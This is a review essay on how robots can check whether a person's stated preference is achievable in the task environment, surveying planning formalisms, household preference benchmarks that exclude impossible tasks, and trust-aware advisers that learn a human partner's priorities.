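# Checking whether a person's stated preference fits the task environment before a robot acts on it

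## What it means for a preference to fit a task environment

People who give a robot a job often care how the robot does it as well as whether it finishes. For example, they may want fragile cups kept low down or the floor cleared before noon. Roboticists call such wishes preferences and have developed many ways for robots to learn and act on them. Whether a robot can act on a particular preference depends on the task environment, which consists of the objects, the space, the other people present, the robot's own abilities, and the rules that determine what each action does.

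For example, a robot might have to put eight boxes on a shelf. Each box is 15 cm wide, the shelf is 100 cm wide and one box deep, and the owner wants nothing stacked. The boxes need 120 cm side by side, so the robot can't do the job the way the owner wants. It could do so with six boxes, which need 90 cm. It could also shelve all eight if there were a second shelf across the room, but it carries one box at a time, so the two left over would require two extra trips.

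The owner says the same thing in all three cases. Those words are a stated preference, which is what a person says or otherwise signals about how the robot should do a task. The underlying preference is what the owner would want if they had accurate information about the shelf and the robot. For example, an owner who wrongly believes the shelf is 130 cm wide may be willing to stack two boxes after measuring it.

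### Rewards and constraints

Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard version, which has four parts. The states are the situations that can arise, here every arrangement of boxes and robot. The actions are what the robot can do, such as lifting a box or putting it down. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, which is zero for any state where a 15 cm box sits in the 10 cm gap left after the sixth box. The reward function assigns a number to each step, perhaps a point for every box on the shelf and a deduction for every trip. The robot looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

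States, actions and transitions describe the task environment. Preferences are usually added to the reward, for example as a penalty for each stacked box. This is convenient, but it hides whether a preference can be satisfied, because some policy always scores highest in a finite task. Given eight boxes and one short shelf, the optimiser returns a plan that stacks two boxes or leaves two on the floor, depending on the size of the penalty, and the output doesn't show that the owner's wish is impossible. In *Text2Interaction*, Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024) object to the same practice for another reason: somebody has to balance the preference by hand against success at the task.

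Planning researchers distinguish requirements from preferences by using hard and soft constraints. In *On Planning with Preferences in HTN* (2009), breaking a hard constraint eliminates a plan, while missing a soft one only makes the plan poorer. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to household robots. For a cleaning robot, picking up every small object from the floor is a hard constraint, and the order is a soft one. The paper adopts a definition of a preference as a condition the user would like a plan to meet but will accept going unmet if meeting it costs too much or conflicts with something else.

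Under that definition, the user has agreed in advance that the preference may go unmet. An owner whose boxes hold glass might not agree to that, and the words "nothing stacked" don't specify whether the constraint is hard or soft. A check for fit can postpone that question by treating the preference as hard for the moment and testing whether any plan can complete the task without violating it.

### A working definition

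Of all the plans the robot could execute in the environment, take the set that completes the task and the set that satisfies the preference. The preference is compatible with the environment if the two sets overlap. In symbols, with $T$ for the executable plans that complete the task and $S$ for the executable plans that satisfy the preference, compatibility means

$$T \cap S \neq \emptyset.$$

This definition is the reference's own synthesis. Its closest precedent is in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2010), which defines a preferred solution as a plan that matches the user's preferences, can run from the starting state and reaches the goal. In the paper's example, hitch-hiking is possible and would get a traveller to the destination, but it isn't a preferred solution because the traveller loathes it. A preference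 is compatible with the task environment if a plan with all three properties exists.

*We'll give you what you want* (Abdel-Keream, Bessler and colleagues, 2023) defines a preference as a person's disposition to lean towards certain choices among a set of options. The options are hypothetical situations, such as drinking tea in a kitchen where nobody has made any, so a person can prefer one to another even when neither is available. One of the paper's four questions for a robot is therefore which preferences it can fulfil, for example when the house has no sugar but does have another sweetener.

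The check can come out in four ways:

1. No executable plan satisfies the preference. The owner wants the red box at the left end, and none of the boxes is red.
2. Some plans satisfy the preference, but all of them fail the task. Eight boxes on one shelf is strictly a case of this kind, since the robot can avoid stacking by leaving two boxes on the floor.
3. Some plans do both, at a price. With the second shelf the price is two trips; with six boxes it is zero.
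4. The robot does not yet know enough to tell. It has not measured the boxes, or it cannot see whether the second shelf is full.

The missing red box and the short shelf both make a preference incompatible, but only the second leaves the owner a choice. The red box can't go at the left end because it isn't there. The owner of the short shelf can still have six boxes in an unstacked row, if the other two matter less than tidiness. A preference that only forbids something always leaves such a choice, because a robot can satisfy it by doing nothing. An idle robot would therefore get full marks on a test that scored these preferences without checking whether the task succeeded. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation, avoids this by counting a preference as met only in runs where the task succeeds.

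Things other than width can also get in the way. The home-robot system *COMMET* (2025) deals with several kinds of conflict that interrupt a task, including a missing target, a space another person is using, and a closed door or full container.

### The price of a preference

When a preference is compatible, the robot can still ask what it costs. The price of a preference $p$ is the gap between the best plan overall and the best plan that honours the preference:

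$$\text{price}(p) = \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in T \cap S} V(\pi)$$

Here $V(\pi)$ measures how well plan $\pi$ does the task, ignoring the preference. Suppose the person prefers that boxes not be stacked, and let $V$ be minus the number of extra trips. With eight boxes and two shelves, the best plan overall stacks two boxes and scores 0, while the best plan without stacking scores −2. Following the preference therefore reduces the best possible score by 2. If no feasible plan satisfies the preference, the reduction is infinite by convention.

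The formula follows work on the "price of fairness", which measures how much total benefit a group gives up when an allocation has to be fair. *On the Price of Fairness of Allocating Contiguous Blocks* (2022) uses a ratio and has the same convention for goods, making the price infinite if every fair allocation is worthless. *The Price of Opportunity Fairness in Matroid Allocation Problems* (2024) considers both a ratio and a difference. The difference suits robots better because a best plan with no extra trips would put a zero into the ratio. The formula also departs from *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), which takes the worst case over all possible instances. That is right for judging a rule, but a robot about to lift a box needs the price for the room it is in.

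Knowing how much work a preference requires does not settle whether the robot should follow it. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) describes the usual rule for soft goals, under which a plan's utility is the value of the soft goals it achieves minus the plan's cost. By that rule, the robot should use the second shelf if keeping the boxes unstacked is worth more than two trips to the owner. Only the owner knows that value, and the owner can hardly weigh it against the two trips if nobody has mentioned them.

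Many preferences also come in degrees. The robot could stack two boxes and make no extra trips, stack one and make one, or stack none and make two. No plan is better than another on both stacking and trips, so all three are Pareto-optimal. *Optimal Cost-Preference Trade-off Planning with Multiple Temporal Tasks* (2023) notes that cost and preference often compete, and aims to compute every such plan so that a person can choose among them.

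A measure that looks similar can miss an impossible preference. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that puts groceries into a refrigerator, and defines a plan's "disadvantage" as how much less it satisfies the preference than the best plan in a library of candidates. If the robot's best plan for the eight boxes leaves 75% of them as the owner wants, and the library contains nothing better, the plan's disadvantage is zero. The measure works for deciding when the robot has asked the user enough questions, which is its purpose in *APRICOT*, but a low score is not evidence that the preference fits the environment.

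### When the robot cannot yet tell

Robots rarely know the whole scene. The definition extends to this case if the robot holds a belief $b(E)$, a probability for each environment $E$ that it might be in. The quantity of interest is then the probability that a satisfying plan exists:

$$q(p) = \sum_{E} b(E)\,\mathbf{1}\left[\,T_E \cap S_E \neq \emptyset\,\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 in environments where the two sets overlap and 0 elsewhere. If the only other storage is a closed cupboard, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that the cupboard has room for two boxes, then $q$ is 0.6.

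Thumm and colleagues work with a close relative of this quantity. They assume that a user is satisfied only if the plan is feasible and also meets the preference, and so they choose the plan for which

$$P(\text{preference met} \mid \text{plan feasible}) \times P(\text{plan feasible})$$

is highest. A product has an advantage over a weighted sum here: if either factor is zero the whole is zero, and no amount of success at the task can buy back an ignored preference. But it rates one plan at a time. Imagine two closed cupboards, exactly one of them with room, and no clue which. A satisfying plan certainly exists, so $q$ is 1, yet a plan that commits to one cupboard has only a 50% chance. Opening a door first closes the gap. A low score for a plan may therefore mean that the preference doesn't fit, or only that the robot should look before choosing.

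Limited search causes the same confusion. Wang and colleagues have a language model draft a plan for the refrigerator, test each placement for collisions against a three-dimensional model of the shelves, and return any errors to the language model for another try. In one trial, the first draft put a red bell pepper and a pineapple together on the bottom shelf, and after the collision test the planner moved the pepper to the right side of the top shelf. The loop stops when every object has a feasible place or the allowed tries run out, but the second outcome does not prove that no plan exists. In the hardest of the real-robot scenarios, 96% of objects got a collision-free place and 89% went where the preference called for. For the remaining 11%, the score doesn't show whether the preferred placement was impossible in that refrigerator or the planner failed to find it. Wang and colleagues note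 that their planner cannot guarantee hard constraints, and propose putting it inside a complete search, which finds a plan whenever one exists.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) determines how sure a robot should be before acting from the loss assigned to each mistake. Its method chooses between executing an instruction, asking about it and refusing it, whichever has the lowest expected loss. By default, the loss is 3 for attempting an infeasible instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking in either case. When the only doubt is between clear and infeasible, the robot should execute if the probability of "clear" exceeds 2/3, refuse if it is below 1/4, and ask in between. The paper's categories apply to whole instructions, but the same calculation can be used for preferences. At a probability of 0.6, the robot with the closed cupboard should ask. The operator sets the losses, so any arbitrariness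 in them also affects the thresholds.

### Ambiguous, harmful and changing preferences

An incompatible preference is easy to confuse with an ambiguous or infeasible instruction. Derner calls an instruction ambiguous when it has several admissible readings that lead to different robot actions, and infeasible when it needs an object, location or capability that the robot lacks. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, also distinguish physical infeasibility from ambiguity. Whether a preference fits can depend on how it is read, so the robot has to settle the reading before it can check the fit. For example, if the owner of the boxes doesn't count a box on a wire rack above the others as stacked, eight boxes may fit on the shelf after all.

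The same request can also be clear, ambiguous or infeasible depending on the robot. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone saying "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread. The request is clear for a cooking robot, which should make coffee. It is infeasible for a cleaning robot, which can do nothing useful. It is ambiguous for a massage robot, which could help in more than one way and may need to ask.

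A check for fit can't replace a safety check, because it passes any preference the robot can carry out, including harmful ones. For example, many plans would satisfy an owner who wants the boxes lined up across a fire exit. Derner gives safety priority: an instruction that breaks a safety rule counts as unsafe even if it is also infeasible, and executing one carries a penalty of 20. If the robot is unsure whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, it should execute it only if the probability of "clear" exceeds 18/19.

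When a person's preferences change, measuring the room won't show which preference to follow. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to help her order some. The assistant could comply with either request, but it is unclear which one it should follow. In care work, the change may be quite ordinary. Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024) point out in *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* that illness or fatigue can alter how someone wants a task done.

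Sometimes the environment changes while the preference stays the same. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot one memory for the user and another for the scene. The robot stores that a user is vegetarian and that there may be a carrot under a certain cover. If it lifts the cover and finds meat, it should revise its plan and its record of the scene, but not the user's dietary preference.

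Preferences can also conflict with one another. In *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2009) study how hard it is to test whether a set of preference statements is consistent. Even a consistent set may not fit the task environment, because some preferences conflict only in certain environments. Narcomey and colleagues mention a user who wants the robot to operate the kitchen cupboards as little as possible and also to keep them closed. These wishes conflict if every cupboard starts open, because the robot has to operate the cupboards to close them, but if they all start closed, it can satisfy both wishes by leaving them alone.

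### Two senses of "adaptable"

Writers on human-robot interaction call both robots and people "adaptable". A robot is adaptable in this sense if it can change its behaviour to suit the person. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) gives examples such as a robot tutor that adjusts its feedback to a child's pace of learning. The term "assumed-adaptable preference" uses the robot sense of the word, and means a preference that a method assumes, without testing the environment, the robot can satisfy.

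In the other sense, the person changes. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) defines adaptability as the probability $\alpha$ that the human switches to the robot's goal. In its example, a user steers a robot arm towards the left of two bottles when the right one is the better choice. The user is certain to switch once the robot's goal is apparent if $\alpha = 1$, and insists on the left bottle if $\alpha = 0$. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) measures something like the opposite, called stubbornness. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) surveys the earlier work and distinguishes robot adaptation, human adaptation and mutual adaptation.

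The robot can adapt to the owner by finding the second shelf, or the owner can adapt to the shelf by saying "fine, stack two". The owner's flexibility gets the boxes put away, but it does not make the original preference compatible, because compatibility depends on which plans exist, whereas $\alpha$ describes a person. A robot that estimates a high $\alpha$ and does not check for fit might talk people out of preferences it could have honoured.

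### Where robots get preferences

The simplest source of a preference is a direct statement. In *Text2Interaction*, a user asks to be handed a screwdriver so that it is comfortable to grab, and a language model turns the request into a sequence of skills, a scoring function for the motion and settings for the controller. People also state preferences indirectly. In one *LIBERO-PeRM* prompt, a mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, and the robot has to work out that it should use the handle. Because stating a preference takes so little effort, people can easily ask for something that isn't possible in the room.

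A second source is comparison, in which Narcomey and colleagues show a simulated user two runs of the same task and record which one the user picks. The choice can be hard to interpret. If the chosen run both closed the cupboards and served the snacks before setting out the dishes, the user may have cared about either. Both runs reach the goal, though, so whatever the robot learns describes something that was possible in that kitchen. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, add a newer kind of feedback, in which a person moves objects in the scene while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved objects can explain the correction.

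Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual MDP problem of finding behaviour that suits a given reward function. The robot observes what a person does and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. It can even observe a room with nobody in it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) rests on the idea that people have arranged a place to suit themselves before the robot arrives, so the arrangement is evidence of what they like.

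What a person has done is evidence of what they could manage as well as what they prefer. Li and colleagues, who learn preferences from observed plans, give the example of a poor graduate student who would rather travel by car but nearly always walks. A robot that only counted trips would conclude that the student likes walking. To account for options that were never open, they use an automated planner to generate alternatives to what the student did, and correct the counts using these alternatives. Similarly, an owner whose other shelves have no stacked boxes may dislike stacking, or may never have owned more boxes than would fit in a row.

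## Household planning tests that contain only preferences the robot can satisfy

If a robot can satisfy every preference in a test, it gains nothing by checking whether they fit the environment, so researchers can leave out the check without realising it. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) provide a clear example in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*. They acknowledge in their introduction that physical constraints limit which preferences a robot can realise, and their method, In-Context Learning from Human Feedback (ICLHF), aims to respect both preferences and constraints. In-context learning means that a language model learns from text in its prompt, without any change to the model itself.

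### A benchmark of achievable wishes

ICLHF has two feedback loops. In the preference loop, a person tells the robot what to change, or moves things around in daily life, and the language model turns this into a written list of preferences. When the list gets too long for the prompt, the model condenses it into more general statements about the person.

In the physical loop, the language model plans the task by sorting the objects into groups, placing the groups relative to one another and then arranging the objects within each group. It outputs a scene graph, whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations such as "on" or "in". The graph can specify that a cup is on a tray without specifying where, so a separate program called the pose synthesizer works out each object's position and rotation by numerical optimisation. In a test with three to five objects on a dining table, the optimiser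 placed everything without collisions 100% of the time, compared with 56.67% for an earlier method that used a language model to choose positions and rotations.

The robot then carries out the plan. If it tries to put something into a closed container or knocks over a pile, the language model receives a description of the failure and plans again. This continues until the plan meets both the physical constraints and the preferences. Li and colleagues describe no other way for the process to end, so a robot given an incompatible preference would presumably keep replanning.

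Their benchmark could not expose this problem. It has 15 tidying, cleaning, packing and loading activities in 22 scenarios, with 1,596 objects in total. Each type of task has a default preference. For tidying a table, the person wants everything laid flat and nothing stacked, like the owner of the eight boxes. For unloading a car, the person wants everything in the same container. The researchers chose each preference to ensure "at least one solution that aligns with the preference in the current context". They also considered difficulty, noting that the single-container preference leaves far fewer feasible plans. In the notation of the previous section, $T \cap S$ varies in size across the benchmark but is never empty.

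Li and colleagues used a simpler tabletop test with five to ten objects to measure what in-context learning adds. Some trials used everyday items, and others used plain boxes and cylinders, which offer a language model few clues about how people would arrange them.

| Objects | Measure | With in-context learning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and cylinders | Feasibility of the plan | 12.98 | 8.44 |
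| Boxes and cylinders | Learning the preference | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Boxes and cylinders | Applying the preference | 85.48 | 66.67 |
| Everyday items | Feasibility of the plan | 26.45 | 10.74 |
| Everyday items | Learning the preference | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Everyday items | Applying the preference | 93.33 | 89.02 |

The learning score measures how close in meaning the preference the model wrote down is to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Feasibility combines whether the plan makes logical sense and whether the robot can physically execute it. The paper gives no unit for feasibility, so only the relative changes are informative. In-context learning raised it by about half for plain shapes and more than doubled it for everyday items. The planner was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model several generations old, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

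A newer model would score higher, but the test would still have the same gap. When a solution exists, an infeasible plan is the planner's mistake, and the benchmark catches such mistakes well. It can't show whether the robot would recognise a preference that no plan could satisfy, or what it would do next. The tabletop test can't show this either, because its simulated person's preference, unlike a real person's, was derived from the objects by a rule. The simulated person wanted boxes and cylinders mixed if boxes made up less than a third or more than two-thirds of the objects, and wanted them apart otherwise.

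The paper reports that plans became less logical as the number of objects grew, and that without in-context learning the model often invented nonexistent actions to try to handle the preference. A planner that invents actions probably can't be relied on to stop and report that a preference is impossible.

### Finding out what the person wants

APRICOT, the refrigerator system of Wang and colleagues (2024), accounts for geometry more carefully than most, and Wang and colleagues state in the abstract that some preferences are not feasible. But its preference-learning component relies on two assumptions that exclude infeasible preferences.

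APRICOT starts from two demonstrations of a user putting groceries away. A language model writes five candidate preferences that could explain both demonstrations, and each starts with a probability of 1/5. The system drafts a plan for every candidate, then asks the user the yes-or-no question that should reduce uncertainty most. It updates the probabilities after each answer and stops asking when one plan does well enough across the candidates that remain plausible. On 100 simulated cases, it found the right preference 58% of the time, after an average of 2.15 questions. A method that summarised the demonstrations without asking anything scored 35%, and two methods that left the questioning to a language model scored 39% and 43%.

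The first assumption, which Wang and colleagues state themselves, is that the candidates include the true preference or one that leads to equally good plans. Candidate sets that included neither account for 11 of the 42 failures (26.2%).

The other assumption is that some plan fully satisfies the true preference. The accuracy measure depends on this because it counts a candidate preference as correct only if the resulting plan fully satisfies the true one. If the true preference were impossible, APRICOT could state it exactly and still be marked wrong. The stopping rule that Wang and colleagues treat as ideal has the same problem. Under that rule, the system keeps asking questions until one plan fully satisfies every candidate consistent with the evidence, but no such plan exists if any of those candidates is impossible. In practice, they use the "disadvantage" score described earlier, so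 the questions can end even when the preference is impossible.

These problems don't arise in the dataset because the objects and positions in both the demonstrations and the test cases were sampled to satisfy the true preference. Otherwise, a preference that could be satisfied with the seven objects in a demonstration might be impossible to satisfy in the fuller refrigerator of a test case, which involves ten.

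Learning a preference and planning with it are separate skills, and Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, measure them separately. Their benchmark, Preference-based Planning, contains 290 preferences: 75 about details of an action, such as how full to pour a glass, 135 about categories, such as which foods go in the fridge, and 80 about the order of tasks. In each trial a model receives three demonstrations and then a vague instruction in a new scene. The score is the number of steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its plan into the correct one, so lower is better. In the version published in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which received the demonstrations as text, made these average errors:

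| Type of preference | Planning straight from demonstrations | Stating the inferred preference first | Given the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Order of tasks | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |

For categories, almost all the difficulty is in working out what the person wants. When GPT-5.5 was given the true preference, its plans were nearly perfect, and three other strong models did about as well. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is inference rather than planning. This conclusion fits the order of tasks less well, because an error of 9.77 remains even when the model is given the true preference.

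The benchmark never tests whether a preference fits the environment, so near-perfect planning from a known preference doesn't show that a model can check for fit. Xu and colleagues built each episode by picking a preference, then a scene, then the objects, and having a rule-based planner produce the actions. Some of the preferences are odd, such as putting fruit on the bed, but the planner could carry them out. The scoring also gives no credit for abstaining. An empty plan differs from the correct one by the correct plan's whole length, which averages 15.8 steps for categories. Declining every task would therefore score about as badly as the weakest models, which averaged between 15 and 16 when they planned directly from demonstrations. An impossible preference would have no correct plan to compare against.

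### How impossible tasks get removed

The same filtering happens in work on ordinary household instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied-Reasoner*, trained a model to search rooms for objects and move them. Their example of an invalid training instruction is "move the sofa to the corner" when the room has no sofa or the sofa can't be moved. To keep such instructions out, they wrote templates with conditions, for example that the robot can pick up the object it is asked to fetch, and had GPT-4o write code to check the conditions against the simulator's records.

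This choice affected what the model learned. After the first round of training, it sometimes opened a refrigerator, found no egg and answered that the egg did not exist. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treated this as a fault, since the egg could have been elsewhere. They trained the model further on 6,246 successful runs, most of which took several attempts to find the object, and its success rate rose from 25.4% to 65.4%. A final round of training on correcting its own mistakes raised the rate to 80.9%. The model learned to keep looking, which was right in rooms that always contained the object, but it had no examples of a thorough search that correctly concluded the object was absent.

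Other researchers have removed impossible tasks from an existing benchmark. SafeAgentBench tests whether household agents avoid hazardous actions. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found many logically impossible instructions in the benchmark's kitchen tasks, such as one that mentioned a mug when the kitchen had only a cup. They corrected or removed these. Where an object was hidden in a closed container, they added a hint such as "which is in the Fridge", because a model working from a still image couldn't have known where the object was. This left 210 tasks in 28 kitchens. The clean-up made sense for a study of safety, but the request for the missing mug could have been used to test whether an agent notices a false premise.

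Many recent benchmarks have a similar step. *SCOPER* (2026) ran every candidate task with a "teacher" program and discarded those it didn't complete. *GroundAct* (2025) used expert programs for the same purpose, and *AdaPlanBench* (2026) dropped sets of preferences that contradict one another. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a check very close to the one that the owner of the eight boxes needed. Before training, a program compares the size of each object with the surface assigned to it, and rejects the task if the objects don't fit. The builders use this automatic check to clean their data, and the robot never has to run it.

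### Why researchers want solvable tasks

One argument for including only preferences the robot can satisfy is that failure on an impossible task doesn't show whether the robot understood the person. Xu and colleagues could separate inference errors from planning errors only because they had a correct plan for every trial. Many tasks are also impossible only because of bugs. *AsgardBench* (2026) excluded simulated kitchens in which objects appeared below the floor or an invisible barrier blocked a surface, faults unrelated to anyone's preferences.

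This is a good reason to score preference learning on solvable items. It doesn't justify leaving the impossible ones out of the evaluation altogether, especially when the aim is a robot that balances preferences against physical limits, because a test without them penalises checking. Suppose a robot succeeds at a share $s$ of the possible requests it attempts. Adding a check makes it wrongly decline a share $f$ of possible requests and rightly decline a share $d$ of impossible ones. If a fraction $r$ of all requests are impossible, and a correct refusal counts as a success, the check improves the overall score only when

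$$r\,d > (1-r)\,f\,s.$$

When $r = 0$, as in all these tests, the check can't raise the score, and any mistake it makes lowers it. With $s = 0.8$, $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the check raises the score only if more than about 4% of requests are impossible. Wu and colleagues' safety checker led the agent to reject 20.2% of safe, completable tasks, and with $f$ at that level the threshold rises to about 15%. I know of no reliable figure for how often people ask household robots for impossible things, and tests that filter out such requests can't provide one.

 

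Researchers can include impossible requests and still know the right answer. *HERA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with records and tools, pairs feasible and infeasible versions of the same request that differ only by a specified change to the environment. The builders run a reference solution on the feasible version. For the infeasible one, they identify what blocks the task and check whether another permitted approach would get round it. Other benchmarks contain only impossible instructions, so an agent can do well on them by refusing everything.

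Pairs of this kind would suit household preferences. In Li and colleagues' table-tidying task, the person could ask for everything to lie flat, once with objects that fit on the table and once with more than it can hold. Simple geometry would show whether the objects fit. A robot that always went ahead or always declined would get at most half of the items right.

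## Search and carrying tasks in which robots adopt or resist a person's preference

The household tests measure whether a robot can carry out a preference. A robot working in a team with a person may also have its own estimate of how best to do the job, and it must either keep that estimate or defer to the person's preference. Researchers on "value alignment", which in robotics usually means giving the robot the same priorities as its human partner, have mostly assumed that the robot should defer. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, notes that alignment research deals mainly with people in general rather than particular teams. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested whether a team benefits when the robot adopts the person's priorities.

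### Searching a town for gunmen

Participants in the experiment play a soldier who searches 40 buildings in a video game. Before each search, a drone reports the chance that a gunman is inside, and an automated adviser recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. The participant makes the final decision. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds. A participant who goes in without it loses 5 points of health if there is a gunman. The relevant preference is how much the participant cares about health compared with time, and the adviser represents it as two weights that add up to 1.

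A participant can act on any pair of weights, but extreme ones fit this mission badly. Gunmen were in 23 of the 40 buildings. A soldier who never sent the armoured robot would lose 115 points of health, but starts with only 100. Always sending it would take about 10 of the 25 minutes allowed. The adviser can't account for either limit, because its model tracks only the participant's trust from one building to the next.

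Bhat and colleagues call this model a trust-aware Markov decision process. Besides the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards, it includes a model of how people respond to advice. For each participant, it keeps a running total $s$ for advice that turned out well and another, $f$, for advice that turned out badly. Expected trust is $s/(s+f)$. Advice turned out well if, once it is known whether a gunman was there, the recommended choice was at least as good as the alternative by the participant's own weights. How much each success or failure adds to its total varies from person to person.

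Trust then determines how likely the participant is to do what the adviser recommends:

$$P(\text{follow}) = t + (1-t)\,q$$

Here $t$ is trust and $q$ is the chance that the participant would have made the same choice without advice. This chance is higher for choices with a higher expected reward. With trust at 0.6 and $q$ at 0.3, the participant follows the advice 72% of the time. The adviser bases each recommendation on both the current building and how the advice will affect trust, since a participant who has lost trust will ignore more of its later advice.

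The adviser learns the participant's weights by inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a probability for each possible weight on health and updates these probabilities after every choice. For example, if the participant rejects its advice and sends in the armoured robot, high weights on health become more likely.

Other researchers have similarly used trust to decide when a robot should ask for help. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a person supervises a mobile robot as it collects objects. For each object, the robot either tries to pick it up or asks for help. A policy that accounted for the supervisor's trust outperformed the best policy that ignored it. Asking for help with a difficult object could increase trust.

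### What adopting the preference achieved

The researchers compared three versions of the adviser. The "non-learner" assumes the participant shares its weights. The "non-adaptive learner" learns the participant's weights and uses them to predict trust and behaviour, but still recommends whatever is best by its own weights. The "adaptive learner" adopts the weights it has learned. Comparing the two learners separates the benefit of knowing a person's preference from the benefit of acting on it.

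Bhat and Shi (2023) report two experiments in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, in which each student played one mission with each adviser. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the adviser started with an informed prior, a good initial estimate of people's weights based on earlier players. In the second, with 24 other students, it started with a uniform prior, which treats every weight as equally likely.

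| Starting estimate | Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Informed | Advice followed (out of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed | Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Uniform | Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uniform | Advice followed (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
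| Uniform | Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed estimate, adopting the preference made no significant difference to trust or performance. Most people in this game care more about health than time, so the adviser already had roughly the right weights and little to adjust. The students were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner (3.70 on a seven-point scale) than on the non-learner (4.34). Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it harder to predict.

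With the uniform estimate, students trusted the adaptive learner much more, felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. Trust in the non-adaptive learner, which learned the preference but did not act on it, was only 0.03 higher than trust in the non-learner. The differences in team performance were not statistically significant in either experiment. Bhat and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the drone's report gave students enough information to decide for themselves. Students made similar choices whatever the adviser recommended, and they preferred the adviser that agreed with them.

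These papers provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the 2024 chapter reports on the same 24 students as the second experiment. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in 12 engineering students, but data collection was still under way, so those 12 may be among the 24.

The performance score also can't show whether a preference suited the mission, because it uses the student's own weights. Suppose a mission ends with 90% of the soldier's health and 20% of the time remaining. A student who puts a weight of 0.9 on health scores 83, while one who puts 0.9 on time scores 27 for the same mission. Calculating how much a preference harms the mission requires a measure of success that doesn't depend on the preference, such as whether the soldier survived and searched every building in time.

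A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) used another task and deliberately gave robots the wrong idea of their partner's attitude to risk, for example by having them treat a cautious person as a risk-taker. Teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with real people. These results suggest that misunderstanding a partner's preference can reduce performance, but they don't show whether the partner's caution was right for the task.

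### How danger changes the value of agreement

Bhat and colleagues also simulated the search with different weights and threat levels. In the simulation, an unprotected encounter with a gunman costs 10 units of health, and sending the armoured robot costs 10 units of time. If $w$ is the weight on health and $p$ is the chance of a gunman, sending the robot is worthwhile at a single building when

$$p > \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

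Someone with a health weight of 0.7 would therefore send the robot when the chance of a gunman is above 43%. An adviser with a weight of 0.5 would never recommend sending it, because the chance would have to exceed 100%. The two agree about every building that looks safe, but they disagree about roughly 30% of buildings in a town where 30% have gunmen, and about 70% in a more dangerous town where 70% do.

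This explains the simulation's main result, that mismatched weights reduce trust in the adviser slightly when the threat level is low and greatly when it is high. It also explains why the mismatch is harmless for some people. A person with a health weight of 0.3 never wants to send the robot either, so the adviser with a weight of 0.5 gives the advice that person wants. In these simulations, learning and adopting the person's weights increased trust only among people who cared more about health than time.

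In one case, trust was low even though the person and the adviser had the same weights. Both were extremely cautious, so the adviser recommended the armoured robot almost everywhere. When only 30% of buildings contain gunmen, the robot is unnecessary 70% of the time. The model counts each of those recommendations as a failure, even though the wasted time hardly matters to someone this cautious. A real person might well be more forgiving, so the result partly reflects how the model defines success.

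From this case, Bhat and colleagues conclude that fully adopting a person's priorities may not always be best, especially when the person is extremely risk-averse, and could reduce both trust and performance. They suggest seeking a compromise between full alignment and none. The simulation results they present measure trust, so their warning about performance has less support.

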